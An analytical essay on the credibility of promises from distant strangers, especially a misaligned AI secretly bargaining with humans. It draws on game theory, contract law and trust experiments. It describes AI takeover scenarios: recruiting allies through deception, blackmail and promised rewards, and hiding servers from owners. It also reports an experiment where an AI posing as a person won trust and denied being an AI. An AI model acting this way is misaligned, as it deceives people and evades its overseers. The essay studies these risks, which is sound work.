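# How a distant, unknown counterparty can make its promises believable, and how recipients can test them

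## Why is a stranger's promise hard to believe?

A promise is credible when the person who receives it has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. Most everyday promises come with such reasons. A buyer knows the shop, has dealt with it before, can ask other customers about it, or can take it to court. Some offers come with none of these. For example, an unknown party contacts a very large number of people, asks each of them to do something, and offers payment or protection afterwards. Nobody has met it, it has no record, and no court can reach it. The party making such an offer is the counterparty, and the person deciding whether to act on it is the recipient.

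Parts of this problem are as old as long-distance trade. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, list what makes a contract binding and what guarantees payment among the age-old questions of such trade. They see both questions returning with AI agents, software that carries out a user's instructions on its own.

People in AI safety worry about promises from a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users do not share. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an openly speculative blog essay, describes such systems recruiting human allies because they need property and servers that nobody can switch off. The AIs would use deception, blackmail and sincere promises that they will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. They would give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies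 would rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to spot. The essay estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could make promises to millions of people at once, which a human swindler would not have time to do.

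Software can already find and pay strangers. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a public marketplace that now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor reported ads for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. It also reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted only 303 separate listings on February 20, so there was less trade than the site's headline numbers suggested. The jobs are small, the agent usually works for a company or developer, and the site holds the money while the work is under way, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The marketplace is therefore weak evidence on whether people would trust an AI that hid from its owner and offered to pay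 later.

### A $60 promise for a $20 act

Suppose a counterparty asks a recipient to do a task that would cost her $20 in time and trouble. The task is worth $100 to the counterparty, which promises to pay her $60 once she has done it.

| What happens | Recipient | Counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | $0 | $0 |
| She acts and it pays | gains $40 | gains $40 |
| She acts and it does not pay | loses $20 | gains $100 |

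If she thinks the probability of payment is p, her expected gain from accepting is 60p − 20 dollars, which is positive only when p is above 1/3. She expects to gain $10 if p is 1/2 and to lose $5 if p is 1/4. Once she has acted, her exposure is $20. Exposure is the most she can lose at a given moment if the counterparty stops delivering.

The threshold is her cost divided by the promised reward, so a bigger promise lowers it. At $200 she needs one chance in ten of being paid, and at $2,000 one in a hundred. But a bluffer, meaning a counterparty that plans to take what she gives and not deliver, can promise any sum because it won't pay, while an honest counterparty gets only $100 from the act and would lose money by promising more. If she has some idea of what the act is worth to the counterparty, an offer of $2,000 should make her think payment much less likely, and her estimate may well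 fall faster than the threshold does.

Once the recipient has acted, the counterparty already has its $100, and paying her $60 brings it nothing further. An honest counterparty therefore ends with $40 and a bluffer with $100. This is the commitment problem, in which a party may gain by breaking its promise once the other side has performed. It can arise even if the counterparty fully intends to pay when it makes the offer, because its reason for paying may be gone once the recipient has acted. A recipient who foresees this refuses, and each side forgoes $40, so an honest counterparty also loses when it has no way to bind itself.

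The argument allows for some honest strangers. Some people keep promises even when they would gain more by breaking them, and developers might train an AI to do the same. If two in five counterparties were honest, the recipient should accept, since that is more than the one in three she needs. But honest counterparties and bluffers send the same message, and without a track record she has little basis for guessing how many are honest. Bluffing also yields two and a half times as much per deal, which gives her some reason to guess low.

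Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the two-sided form of the problem as a "goods game". A buyer and a seller each decide whether to perform. If both do, each gets 3; if neither does, each gets 1; if only one performs, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each party does better by not performing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so self-interested parties do not trade and end up with a total of 2 instead of 6. In the $60 example, only the counterparty can cheat, because the recipient moves first, but the reasoning is the same. Exchanging money and goods at the same time sometimes avoids the problem, but it cannot help when the reward will only exist later.

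Contract law, the usual remedy, changes the payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's version with a court, the side that performs can sue for the agreed price plus some of its costs. If only one side cheats, each party then gets a payoff of 2, so performing becomes the better choice for both. If a court reliably made the counterparty pay the $60 plus costs, a bluffer would be left with less than $40 and would do better to pay on time.

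A court is not quite enough, however. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a misaligned AI that can either buy a resource from humans or steal it. In a single encounter, the AI steals unless humans can credibly threaten to punish it, and the threat is credible only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it go. Small sums easily fail that condition, since a recipient who is owed $60 will not spend $500 on a lawsuit. A bluffer that makes the same offer to a million people collects $100 million of value, and no single victim has a claim worth pursuing.

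### Why nobody can sue an AI agent

If the stranger is an AI agent, the recipient cannot sue it, whatever a lawsuit would cost. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI systems are property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no direct liability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has legal personhood so far, and even one that did would be hard to punish, because AI systems lack the bodies and feelings through which punishment affects people.

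A contract with an agent must therefore bind someone else. For the RentAHuman case, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* considers the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform, but finds no settled answer on which of them an unpaid worker could sue. With an ordinary commercial agent, it may still be possible to hold someone liable. Desai and Riedl note that Air Canada was liable when its customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

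A promise from a misaligned AI that bargains on its own account is much harder to enforce in court. Its owner never authorised the offer and may not know about it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that owners may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. Sometimes the owner has died or is hidden behind anonymous companies. It can also be hard to tell which AI made the promise, because AI agents copy themselves, merge and vanish, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) stress in *How to Count AIs*. In their example, a household asks an AI to speed up its internet connection, and the job passes through a swarm of models from several companies. When federal agents come to the door three months later, some of those models no longer exist.

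Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed legal fixes. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, much as corporations do. Arbel and colleagues propose a company that humans own and AIs run. It would sign with a secure digital certificate, and a recipient it failed to pay could sue it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents register capital from which damages could be paid. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. These are still proposals, and they work best for an AI that comes forward, because an AI hiding from its owner has good reason not to register.

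The AI could instead find a human to sign for it. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* uses a similar stand-in for promises that humans make to an AI, where a person with enforceable contract rights holds the claim on the AI's behalf. If a person stood behind the AI's own promise, the recipient would have somebody to sue. She would still need to know whether that person has $60, and whether a court would uphold a bargain made without the knowledge of the AI's owner. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts between humans and advanced AIs under today's law as unenforceable at best, and forbidden where they conflict with the company's preferences. An AI that pays first also cannot sue a recipient who keeps the money and does nothing.

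Legal reform would also not make the largest promises more believable. Salib and Goldstein observe that no party can credibly commit not to capture or destroy the courts, which matters for any promise that falls due after power shifts.

### Ability, willingness and what the recipient can check

The recipient's estimate of p depends on both whether the counterparty can deliver and whether it will choose to. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has the money and a 60% chance that it would pay if it did. Both figures are above 1/3, but their product is 0.3, so she should refuse. Solid proof of funds would raise p to 0.6 and change her answer. If she put its willingness to pay at only 20%, though, even perfect proof of funds would raise p only to 0.2, still below 1/3. The commitment problem concerns willingness, so even a very rich counterparty can have it.

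An AI's ability to keep a promise is less certain than a rich person's. Salib and Goldstein note that, by default, an AI's owner may take whatever it earns, forbid it to make deals, or delete it. They expect companies to routinely switch off or reprogram even partly misaligned systems, because a replacement whose goals better fit the company's is worth more. An AI could therefore make a sincere promise and, within days, lose its money or be deleted. Reprogramming might also produce a successor with the same name that is able to keep the promise but unwilling to, because it doesn't regard the promise as its own. Both risks grow with the delay between the act and the promised reward.

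Promises also differ in whether the recipient can find out if the counterparty kept them. She can check a $60 payment by looking at her account. By then it is too late to save her $20, but she learns whether the promise was kept and can tell others. If the promise is to delete a file she sent, to keep her name secret, or to look after her family when she is dead, she may never learn of a breach, and in the last case she certainly will not. A promise to protect her against a future danger falls in between, since she finds out only if the danger arrives. If she cannot detect a breach, she cannot react to it, so the counterparty has no reaction to fear. She usually does better to ask instead for something she can check, even if it is nominally worth less.

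### What could change the bluffer's sums

Once the recipient has acted, the counterparty can keep $60 by defaulting. It has a selfish reason to pay only if it would lose more than that by defaulting.

The prospect of future dealings can give a counterparty a reason to keep its promise. Suppose the same offer may be repeated, but the recipient never deals with the counterparty again after one breach. If honest dealing earns $40 a round and cheating earns $100 once, honesty pays better when the chance of another round is always above 60%. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same effect at a much larger scale. In their model, an all-out attack is worth 5,000 and each honest exchange only 3, so trade becomes worth more than attack after 1,667 exchanges, provided that the series has no fixed end. How much future an AI has to protect is open to dispute. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient,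 because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But the secret bargainer is more like an AI that expects its owner to find it and shut it down next month, and so has little future to protect.

If the counterparty pays $20 of the $60 before the recipient acts, she no longer risks a loss. But a bluffer still nets $80 against the honest party's $40, so the advance doesn't make the rest of the money more likely to arrive. A bond can, because it is something of value that the counterparty posts in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. A bond worth more than $60 makes default the worse choice, as long as someone else decides when the counterparty loses the bond.

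That somebody is an outside enforcer, which need not be a state. Its power to deter default depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of imposing it. An enforcer that catches one default in ten must take more than $600 from each defaulter it catches to outweigh the $60.

The last possibility is that others punish the cheat. If the counterparty loses two honest deals elsewhere because it cheated one recipient, it gives up $80 to keep $60. But others have to hear of the breach, and they won't if only the counterparty and the recipient knew about the deal. They also have to recognise the cheat when it comes back. Leibo and colleagues note that people find it difficult and costly to change their bodies and social ties, whereas an agent under sanction can potentially clone itself and acquire new credentials. They conclude that institutions would have to recreate that difficulty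 artificially, for instance by tying each agent's identity to a substantial stake that it forfeits for misconduct.

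## How do people react to offers from someone they do not know?

A recipient in the $60 example forgoes $40 if she turns down an honest stranger and loses $20 if she acts for a bluffer. People make both mistakes. In one part of western Kenya, nearly half of the households that a genuine charity approached turned down about a year's income. In a week-long experiment, nearly half of the participants installed an app because a chat partner they had never met, secretly an AI, asked them to.

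### Households that refused a year's income

The charity GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and asks for nothing in return. In Siaya, a Kenyan county where it had worked since 2011, more than 95% of the households it approached accepted. In July 2015 it moved into a new county, Homa Bay. About 45% of households there and in neighbouring areas declined, according to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016). The standard transfer was $1,000, more than 200 days' pay for a casual labourer.

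According to GiveDirectly, people refused the money because they found it hard to believe that a new organisation would hand out a year's salary without conditions, so they came up with their own explanations, including rumours of cults and devil worship. Other organisations had met resistance in the same area, even to programmes on HIV, clean water and farming.

GiveDirectly considered leaving, but it had a large research project under way and feared the rumours would spread. It set up an outreach team, went on the radio several times, enlisted local opinion leaders and passed on testimonials from past recipients. In parts of Nyando subcounty, refusals fell from 80% to 20% within two months. In Rachuonyo East they stayed near 40% throughout July and August 2016. The charity tried several remedies at once and gives no comparison with places where it tried none, so it is hard to say which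 remedies worked in Nyando, or whether refusals there would have fallen anyway.

*The gift of free money* (Schmidt, 2022) explains the refusals differently. Schmidt, an anthropologist who had been visiting the area for ten years, draws on fifteen long interviews with recipients, people who had refused, residents who did not qualify and former field staff. In his account, people there saw money as part of a relationship. They earned it, got it from family, or took it from a patron who would want loyalty or interest in return. Cash from an anonymous donor fitted none of these, and many people concluded that it had conditions that nobody had told them about yet. Some called it blood money and expected the giver to demand the life of a family member later.

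Other refusals had less to do with the occult. One man told Schmidt that his father and church leaders had taught him never to take anything for free, and he also turned down the $5 Schmidt offered him for the interview. A local politician spread rumours about the charity at funerals. A former GiveDirectly officer said the politician did this because she had tried and failed to become the programme's local face.

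Both accounts include the rumours, but they disagree about what the refusers doubted. GiveDirectly thinks they doubted that the offer was real, while Schmidt thinks many of them feared the consequences of accepting. Simple arithmetic gives Schmidt some support. Signing up required very little of a household, so someone who merely thought the money unlikely to arrive had no strong reason to refuse. Even a one in a hundred chance of getting $1,000 is worth $10. Refusing makes more sense if accepting looks dangerous. Even a household certain to get the $1,000 should refuse if it saw a 10% chance of a later demand that would do it more than $10,000 of harm, and the death of a child is far worse. But fifteen interviews cannot show how many of the refusers reasoned this way, and some may simply not have wanted to look foolish.

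The disagreement affects what an honest stranger should do. A household that only doubts whether the money will come can check its phone, much as Mexican benefit recipients checked their bank balances, and will see a payment to a neighbour as a good sign. But if the household fears a hidden catch, it may see that payment as an attempt to lure it in.

Some households that accepted were no better informed than those that refused. In Siaya many people believed that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had arranged the money, and several field officers told Schmidt that such stories helped the programme win acceptance. Some of the 95% who accepted in Siaya may therefore have done so because they were mistaken about who was paying. In Homa Bay, a mother of eight was still hoping for money that a field officer had told her, three years earlier, she would soon receive. She was in the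 control group of a research trial and was never going to get any. She still trusted the field officers and suspected the village elder of taking her share.

A misaligned AI that bargains in secret would find it harder than GiveDirectly did to get its offers accepted. It could not go on the radio or win over local leaders without exposing itself, and people would be right to suspect that it wanted something. The Kenyan households missed out on money by refusing, but someone who turns down a misaligned AI may be right to refuse even if it would have paid her, because the act it wants could harm other people.

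### What a missing record costs

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small jobs, offers a way to measure how much having no record matters. An employer there can keep a worker's output and refuse to pay for any reason, and the worker cannot appeal. Many workers protect themselves with Turkopticon, a volunteer-run service where they rate employers. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) tested what those ratings are worth to employers and workers.

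Researchers created 36 employer accounts to test how ratings affect recruitment. They planted eight to twelve good reviews on each of 12 accounts, planted bad reviews on another 12, and left the rest unrated. Over three days, they rotated through the accounts an hour at a time, offering the same job from each. It paid 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic items on a grocery receipt.

An audit of real employers then tested whether the ratings gave workers any accurate information. One research assistant picked jobs, in random order, from employers with good, bad or no ratings. Another did the jobs without seeing the ratings, so she could not work harder for the better-rated employers.

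| Employer's ratings | Speed of getting work (badly rated = 100) | Pay per job for equal speed | Jobs left unpaid in the audit | Hourly earnings in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 184 | $0.20 | about 1% | $2.83 |
| None | 136 | $0.37 | about 4% | $1.96 |
| Bad | 100 | $0.59 | about 7% | $1.99 |

An employer with no ratings would therefore have to offer about 37 cents to get workers as quickly as a well-rated one does for 20. This estimate relies on earlier research into how strongly these workers respond to pay. The difference in speed between well-rated and unrated accounts is also fairly uncertain, because it is statistically significant only in the analysis that Benson and colleagues prefer, which drops the last 12 hours and adjusts for the day and the hour. But only 55 of 100 workers in a separate survey mentioned using Turkopticon, so the effect on those who saw the ratings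 was probably larger than the table shows.

Workers were right to be wary of unrated employers and would have earned more by avoiding them, even though these employers paid for about 96% of the jobs. Workers earned about as little per hour from them as from badly rated employers. Benson and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the gap in hourly pay to non-payment and the rest to jobs that took longer.

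An honest newcomer who offers 37 cents a job instead of 20 pays 17 cents more for each one, but a bluffer can make the same offer for free because he doesn't intend to pay. A worker who treats the higher offer as a sign of good faith therefore gives the bluffer an advantage.

Records can also be false. In the recruitment experiment, the researchers had planted the reviews that workers were responding to, and nobody publicly challenged the reviews for 64 hours. On the third afternoon a worker noticed how similar the accounts were and posted a list of them on Reddit. The researchers then explained themselves and promised that everyone would get their money. A bluffer could plant reviews in the same way and disappear before anyone noticed.

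Benson and colleagues also studied seven Turkopticon server outages, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. Badly rated employers saw little change, but workers moved from well-rated employers who seldom posted jobs to well-rated ones they already knew. So honest but obscure employers lose the most when a shared record disappears, and an honest AI that nobody has dealt with would be in much the same position. The AI would be worse off in one respect, because a stranger who offers one large reward may never need the recipient again, whereas a Mechanical Turk employer who cheats a worker saves only a few cents and risks losing the goodwill of someone whose work it often wants again the next week.

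### Trust in an AI that passed for a person

Workers on Mechanical Turk had little besides pay and ratings to judge an offer by. Strangers can also win trust through conversation. In romance-baiting scams, swindlers befriend people by text for weeks before steering them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment on whether an AI could do the befriending.

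The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added typing delays and spelling mistakes, and was instructed to hide that it was an AI. The human partners had six hours of training, and both kinds of partner followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks.

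On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people in the final analysis, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on trust questionnaires and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener.

These percentages correspond to about ten and four volunteers, a difference of about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The human partners were recruited from a university and took part as one of their regular work duties, so a professional swindler might have done better. Installing a free app is a small favour for someone met through a university study, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people would hand over savings or break a rule at work.

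It does show that ordinary suspicion gave little protection. Some volunteers wondered whether the AI was human, and nearly all of them decided it was. One asked directly and believed the denial. Gressel and colleagues later put five such questions to three commercial models with the same instructions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. Once the volunteers learned that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, using clues they had not used before.

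### When people know that the partner is an AI

A misaligned AI might instead be open about what it is, especially if its offer depends on things only an AI could deliver. People seem to be more cautious at first when they know they are dealing with an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for a player's partner. When it did, people trusted the partner less and were less trustworthy themselves, and fairness, cooperation and coordination also fell. More than 3,000 people took part, across five kinds of two-player game, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

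A short conversation can remove much of this caution. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games in university laboratories, and 180 of them knew their partner was GPT-5.2. In each round, both players got 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if neither did. A player who defected alone got 37 and left the other with nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they chatted once before the game. Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

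Even without a chat, the AI cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, so people who held back were mostly misjudging a reliable partner. In these games, talking corrected the mistake of refusing an honest offer.

But GPT-5.2 also had good reason to keep its word. A player who breaks a cooperative run gains 7 points at once, but if the partner then stops cooperating for good, the player loses 13 points in each later round. There are four later rounds on average, so the expected loss is 52 points. By contrast, the counterparty in the $60 example has $60 to gain by defaulting and nothing to lose. The experiment also had no condition in which the AI set out to deceive, so we can't tell from it whether a deceptive AI's chat would have worked as well.

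In these games, players who said they would cooperate as long as the other did went on to do so in 94% to 98% of cases, although that figure mixes human and AI speakers. Players carried out threats to punish only half of the time. Anwar and Georgalos also mention earlier work by Bogliacino and colleagues, in which AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones but each was less likely to convince, so overall trust was about the same.

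*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) included AI partners that often lied. Its 1,152 participants met a new partner in every round, knew whether it was a person or a machine, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Neither side had to keep the agreements they reached. Some AI agents were instructed to be selfish, some to be cooperative, and some to be fair while slightly favouring themselves. The selfish agents often agreed to cooperate and then defected. People cooperated with them least, and in a survey afterwards generally expected others to defect against them too. Each participant met only one kind of agent, over many rounds, so they had time to learn whether to trust its promises, unlike someone who gets a single offer.

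The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy than people. Yet participants cooperated with them less than with other humans. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise, received as much cooperation as humans did. Participants also broke their own promises to machines more often than their promises to people. Many of them seem to have believed the cooperative agent and taken advantage of it. Low cooperation with an AI therefore does not always mean that people disbelieve it, and a recipient may break her side of a bargain even after the AI has kept its own.

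A recipient who must act first cannot exploit the counterparty in this way, so her choice is better evidence of what she believes. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), set up a game of this kind. One player, the selector, had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If given away, the 10 points became 30, and the candidate who received them decided how many to give back. Before choosing, the selector could ask each candidate a question, and both could offer any assurances in reply.

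AI candidates, which ran on GPT-4o, returned about 19 points on average, while human candidates returned about 11 or 12. A selector who could tell them apart should nearly always have picked the AI. Selectors who had not been told that some candidates were AIs chose humans and AIs about equally often. They expected the AIs to return about 14 points, far fewer than they did. By the last round, they also expected about 14 from the humans, who were returning only about 10. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the selectors had mistakenly attributed the AIs' generosity to humans.

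In a second study, some selectors saw labels showing which candidates were AIs. At first they avoided the AIs more than selectors without labels did, but over ten rounds they came to trust them more, and the AIs ended up ahead of the humans. The selectors could learn because they found out after every round how much the candidate had returned, feedback that isn't available for a promise due in ten years.

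Selectors also met different candidates each time, so they learned that AIs in general tended to pay. That was correct in this game, where all the AIs ran on the same model and none had a reason to cheat. Outside the laboratory, people who have had good experiences with ordinary AI assistants may also trust a misaligned AI that has done nothing to earn it.

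## What does payment in advance prove?

A recipient who cannot judge a stranger can at least ask for some of the money first. In the $60 example, an advance of $20 covers her time and trouble but does not make the other $40 more likely to arrive. A bluffer gains from any advance below $100, so some job scammers can afford to pay their victims small sums early on.

She can safely accept the advance, but she may do better to keep the $20 and walk away than to do the task. If she does the task, she gives up $20 of time and trouble for a chance of another $40. That makes sense only if she thinks the probability of payment is at least 1/2, whereas 1/3 was enough without the advance.

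| Paid in advance | Bluffer's profit if she acts | Honest party's profit if she acts | Chance of further payment at which acting is worth her while |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $40 | 1/3 |
| $20 | $80 | $40 | 1/2 |
| $30 | $70 | $40 | 2/3 |
| $40 | $60 | $40 | certainty |
| $60 | $40 | $40 | none, as no more is due |

Once she has the full $60, she has no selfish reason to do the task, and the counterparty now has to trust her.

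Recipients who don't act harm an honest counterparty more than a bluffer. Suppose a counterparty sends $20 to everyone and only one person in four acts. Before subtracting the advances, an honest counterparty makes $60 from each person who acts, while a bluffer makes $100. After subtracting them, the honest counterparty loses an average of $5 per recipient and the bluffer gains $5. If people behave like this, honest counterparties will stop sending advances before bluffers do.

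### Insurance that farmers could pay for later

People respond strongly to the timing of payments, though not always because of trust. Someone who buys ordinary insurance pays first and relies on the insurer to pay out later, much like a recipient who has to act first. *Time versus State in Insurance* (Casaburi and Willis, 2018) reports an experiment in western Kenya in which a company that buys sugarcane offered crop insurance to 605 of its farmers. Some had to pay the full premium at once, and others had to pay at once but got 30% off. For the rest, the company would deduct the full premium, plus interest, from their earnings at harvest 14 to 16 months later.

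Only 5% of farmers took the insurance when they had to pay upfront, and 6% did with the discount. When they could pay at harvest, 72% took it.

Distrust is one possible explanation, since a farmer who pays at harvest loses no premium if the company fails before then. Another is lack of cash, the reason farmers most often gave for turning down the insurance. Casaburi and Willis tested this in another experiment with 120 farmers, giving some of them a cash gift slightly larger than the premium about an hour before the offer. Among those who had to pay at once, the gift raised take-up from 13% to 33%. Without any gift, 76% accepted when they could pay at harvest, so a simple shortage of cash explains only part of the difference.

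Impatience also seems to explain some of it. In a further experiment, farmers chose between free insurance and its price in cash. About half chose the insurance when they would receive their choice immediately, compared with just over 70% when they would receive it in a month. Both groups faced the same risk that the company would fail before the harvest, so distrust of the insurer cannot easily explain the difference.

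Other evidence also counts against distrust as the main reason. A farmer who expects the company to default some of the time is in effect overpaying for insurance bought in advance, so a lower price should raise take-up, but a 30% discount made almost no difference. Farmers who trusted the company more were somewhat keener on the insurance, but the chance to pay later raised take-up about equally among them and the others. Casaburi and Willis accept that fear of default may have played some part.

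Such fear would have been reasonable. Before the harvest, the company ran into financial trouble and closed its factory for several months. Only 48% of the farmers in the main experiment harvested with the company, and the rest lost any right to a payout, even if they had paid up front.

A $20 advance could therefore persuade recipients who are short of cash or impatient, whatever they think of the promise to pay $40 later. It may also persuade people by making them feel they owe something in return, and a bluffer's advance would do that just as well. In the Kenyan experiment, the cash gift raised take-up from 76% to 88% even among farmers who did not have to pay until harvest. Casaburi and Willis suspect that some wanted to return the favour, though the difference is only about four farmers.

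### When an advance does separate honest from dishonest

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something the other side cannot observe. Kirmani and Rao (2000), in *No Pain, No Gain*, give two conditions for a signal of quality to work. Compared with not sending it, sending the signal must leave a good seller better off and a bad seller worse off. The $20 advance fails the second condition. If the recipient will act only if the advance is paid, an honest counterparty gains $40 by paying it and a bluffer gains $80, so both will pay.

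A much larger advance can meet both conditions. Suppose the counterparty gives the recipient $110 as a gift, on top of the $60 it promises for later. A bluffer pays $110 for an act worth $100 and loses $10. An honest counterparty pays $170 for the same act and is $70 down at first, but if keeping its word brings it two more ordinary deals that earn it $40 each, it finishes $10 ahead. The advance must be more than a bluffer gains from the act, and the honest party must expect to earn enough from later deals to make up its initial loss. In a one-off deal, no advance can meet both conditions, because one large enough to deter a bluffer also costs an honest party more than it gets.

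The later deals must also be unavailable to a cheat. Otherwise, a patient cheat could pay for the first few deals and then default on a bigger one.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, show that a higher price can give a seller a reason to perform, because it makes repeat business more valuable. A recipient can apply the same idea by accepting a smaller reward. If the reward is $40 instead of $60, an honest counterparty earns $60 from each deal, and honesty is more profitable than cheating when the chance of another deal is above 40%, rather than 60%. The recipient must then believe that payment is at least 1/2 likely for the smaller reward to be worth accepting, but she has more reason to believe this than if the stranger had offered her a fortune.

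A recipient who hears from a misaligned AI will rarely be able to do these sums, partly because they may not know what their help is worth to it. If an engineer's password is worth $1 million to the AI, it can give the engineer $100,000, cheat them, and still make $900,000. If the AI stole the money, the gift costs it even less. And an AI that needs only one decisive favour, or expects its owner to shut it down soon, cannot expect later deals to repay an honest advance.

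### Money spent where everyone can see it

A counterparty can also spend money in public without giving any to the recipient. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that expensive advertising can inform buyers even if it contains no information about the product. A firm recovers the expense only if customers come back, and they don't come back to a bad product. *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements* (Hertzendorf, 1996) quotes the message that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found in many such campaigns: "We are spending an astronomical amount of money on this ad campaign."

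Spending of this kind avoids the problem of recipients who keep a gift and walk away. Kirmani and Rao similarly point out that customers can abuse low introductory prices but not advertising budgets. But the recipient gets nothing from the spending and still risks her $20, so she should prefer a gift of the same size if she has the choice.

The theory also depends on a good seller gaining more from a new customer than a bad one does. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) describes the economist Richard Schmalensee's objection that good products often cost more to make, so a bad seller can earn more on the first sale and may advertise more. The $60 example is an extreme case, because a bluffer saves the whole cost of delivery. Heavy spending is evidence of honesty only if repeat business is worth more than that saving.

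Evidence from ordinary markets suggests that a stranger may gain little credibility by spending money in advance. Kirmani and Rao consider studies of advertising and quality generally supportive of the theory, but Bagwell calls the support mixed and says the link is generally weak, though stronger for established products. Kirmani and Rao add that buyers do not seem to follow the theory's reasoning unprompted and may see very heavy spending before a launch as a sign of desperation.

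Recipients also have to see the spending. Hertzendorf points out that viewers see only some of a firm's commercials and have to guess the total, so a bad firm can fool some of them by spending less than a good firm would. A firm can address this by putting an obvious expense into each commercial. A viewer who sees Elton John in one advertisement can infer that the firm has spent millions, though such inferences are less safe now that AI can generate a convincing video of a celebrity. A private message is even weaker evidence of spending than a commercial, since it costs almost nothing to send and the recipient cannot see what else the sender has spent. An AI that is hiding from its owner can hardly solve this by advertising publicly.

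### Bonds and hostages

A counterparty that posts a bond gets it back if it keeps its promise, so an honest one loses only the use of the money for a while. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, shows that a bond works if it is worth more to the counterparty than the gain from cheating, which is $60 in the example. The recipient then doesn't need to know whether the counterparty is honest, because even a bluffer that posts the same bond will do better to pay her once she has acted.

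A smaller bond can still protect her if it goes to her when the counterparty defaults. With a $20 bond, she breaks even if the counterparty cheats and gains $40 if it pays, so acting is worthwhile at any chance of payment above zero. A $20 advance protects her equally well, but she can keep it without acting, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 1/2. Raub reports that in experiments, compensation for default has a strong effect on trust.

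A bond can also be too large. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an honest AI will be unable to pay because its owner has frozen its money. With a $200 bond, it makes $40 if it can pay and loses $100 if it can't, an expected loss of $2, so it would rather not make the offer. In Raub's model, too, the bond needs an upper limit as well as a lower one when promises can fail by accident.

The holder of a bond may be dishonest too. Economists often call such a pledge a hostage, as Williamson (1983) does in *Credible Commitments*. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) explains that money seems the ideal hostage but can cause trouble, because the holder may contrive a breach to keep it. He advises a king who must give one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage to send the ugly one. She is worth as much to him as her sister but less to her captors, so they have less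 reason to keep her.

The recipient worries, conversely, that the hostage is worth less to the giver than it seems. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as security for the surrender of a castle. John used the delay to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill him. An AI that offered a copy of itself as a hostage would be in a similar position to John's, but it could replace the copy in minutes.

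A damaging secret can also serve as a hostage. Raub repeats an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure him by confessing to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. A hidden AI could similarly give a recipient evidence of where it is running, which she could pass to its owner if it cheated her. But she might pass it on even if the AI kept its promise, and she could be right to. If one recipient in 100,000 did so, an AI that made this offer to a million people could expect ten reports.

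### One bond or a million advances

A counterparty that sends $20 to each of a million people spends $20 million. If they all act, it would have paid them this money later anyway, but if half of them don't, it has wasted $10 million. A bond that backs every promise in full must be larger, just over $60 million, but an honest counterparty gets it back. If it could have earned 5% a year on the money, tying it up for a month costs $250,000, or 25 cents a recipient.

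| For a million recipients who all act | Gifts | Visible spending | One public bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that makes bluffing a mistake | over $100 million | over $100 million | over $60 million |
| Cost to an honest counterparty | all of it | all of it | interest while the money is tied up |
| What a cheated recipient has | her gift | nothing | a payout, if the terms give her one |

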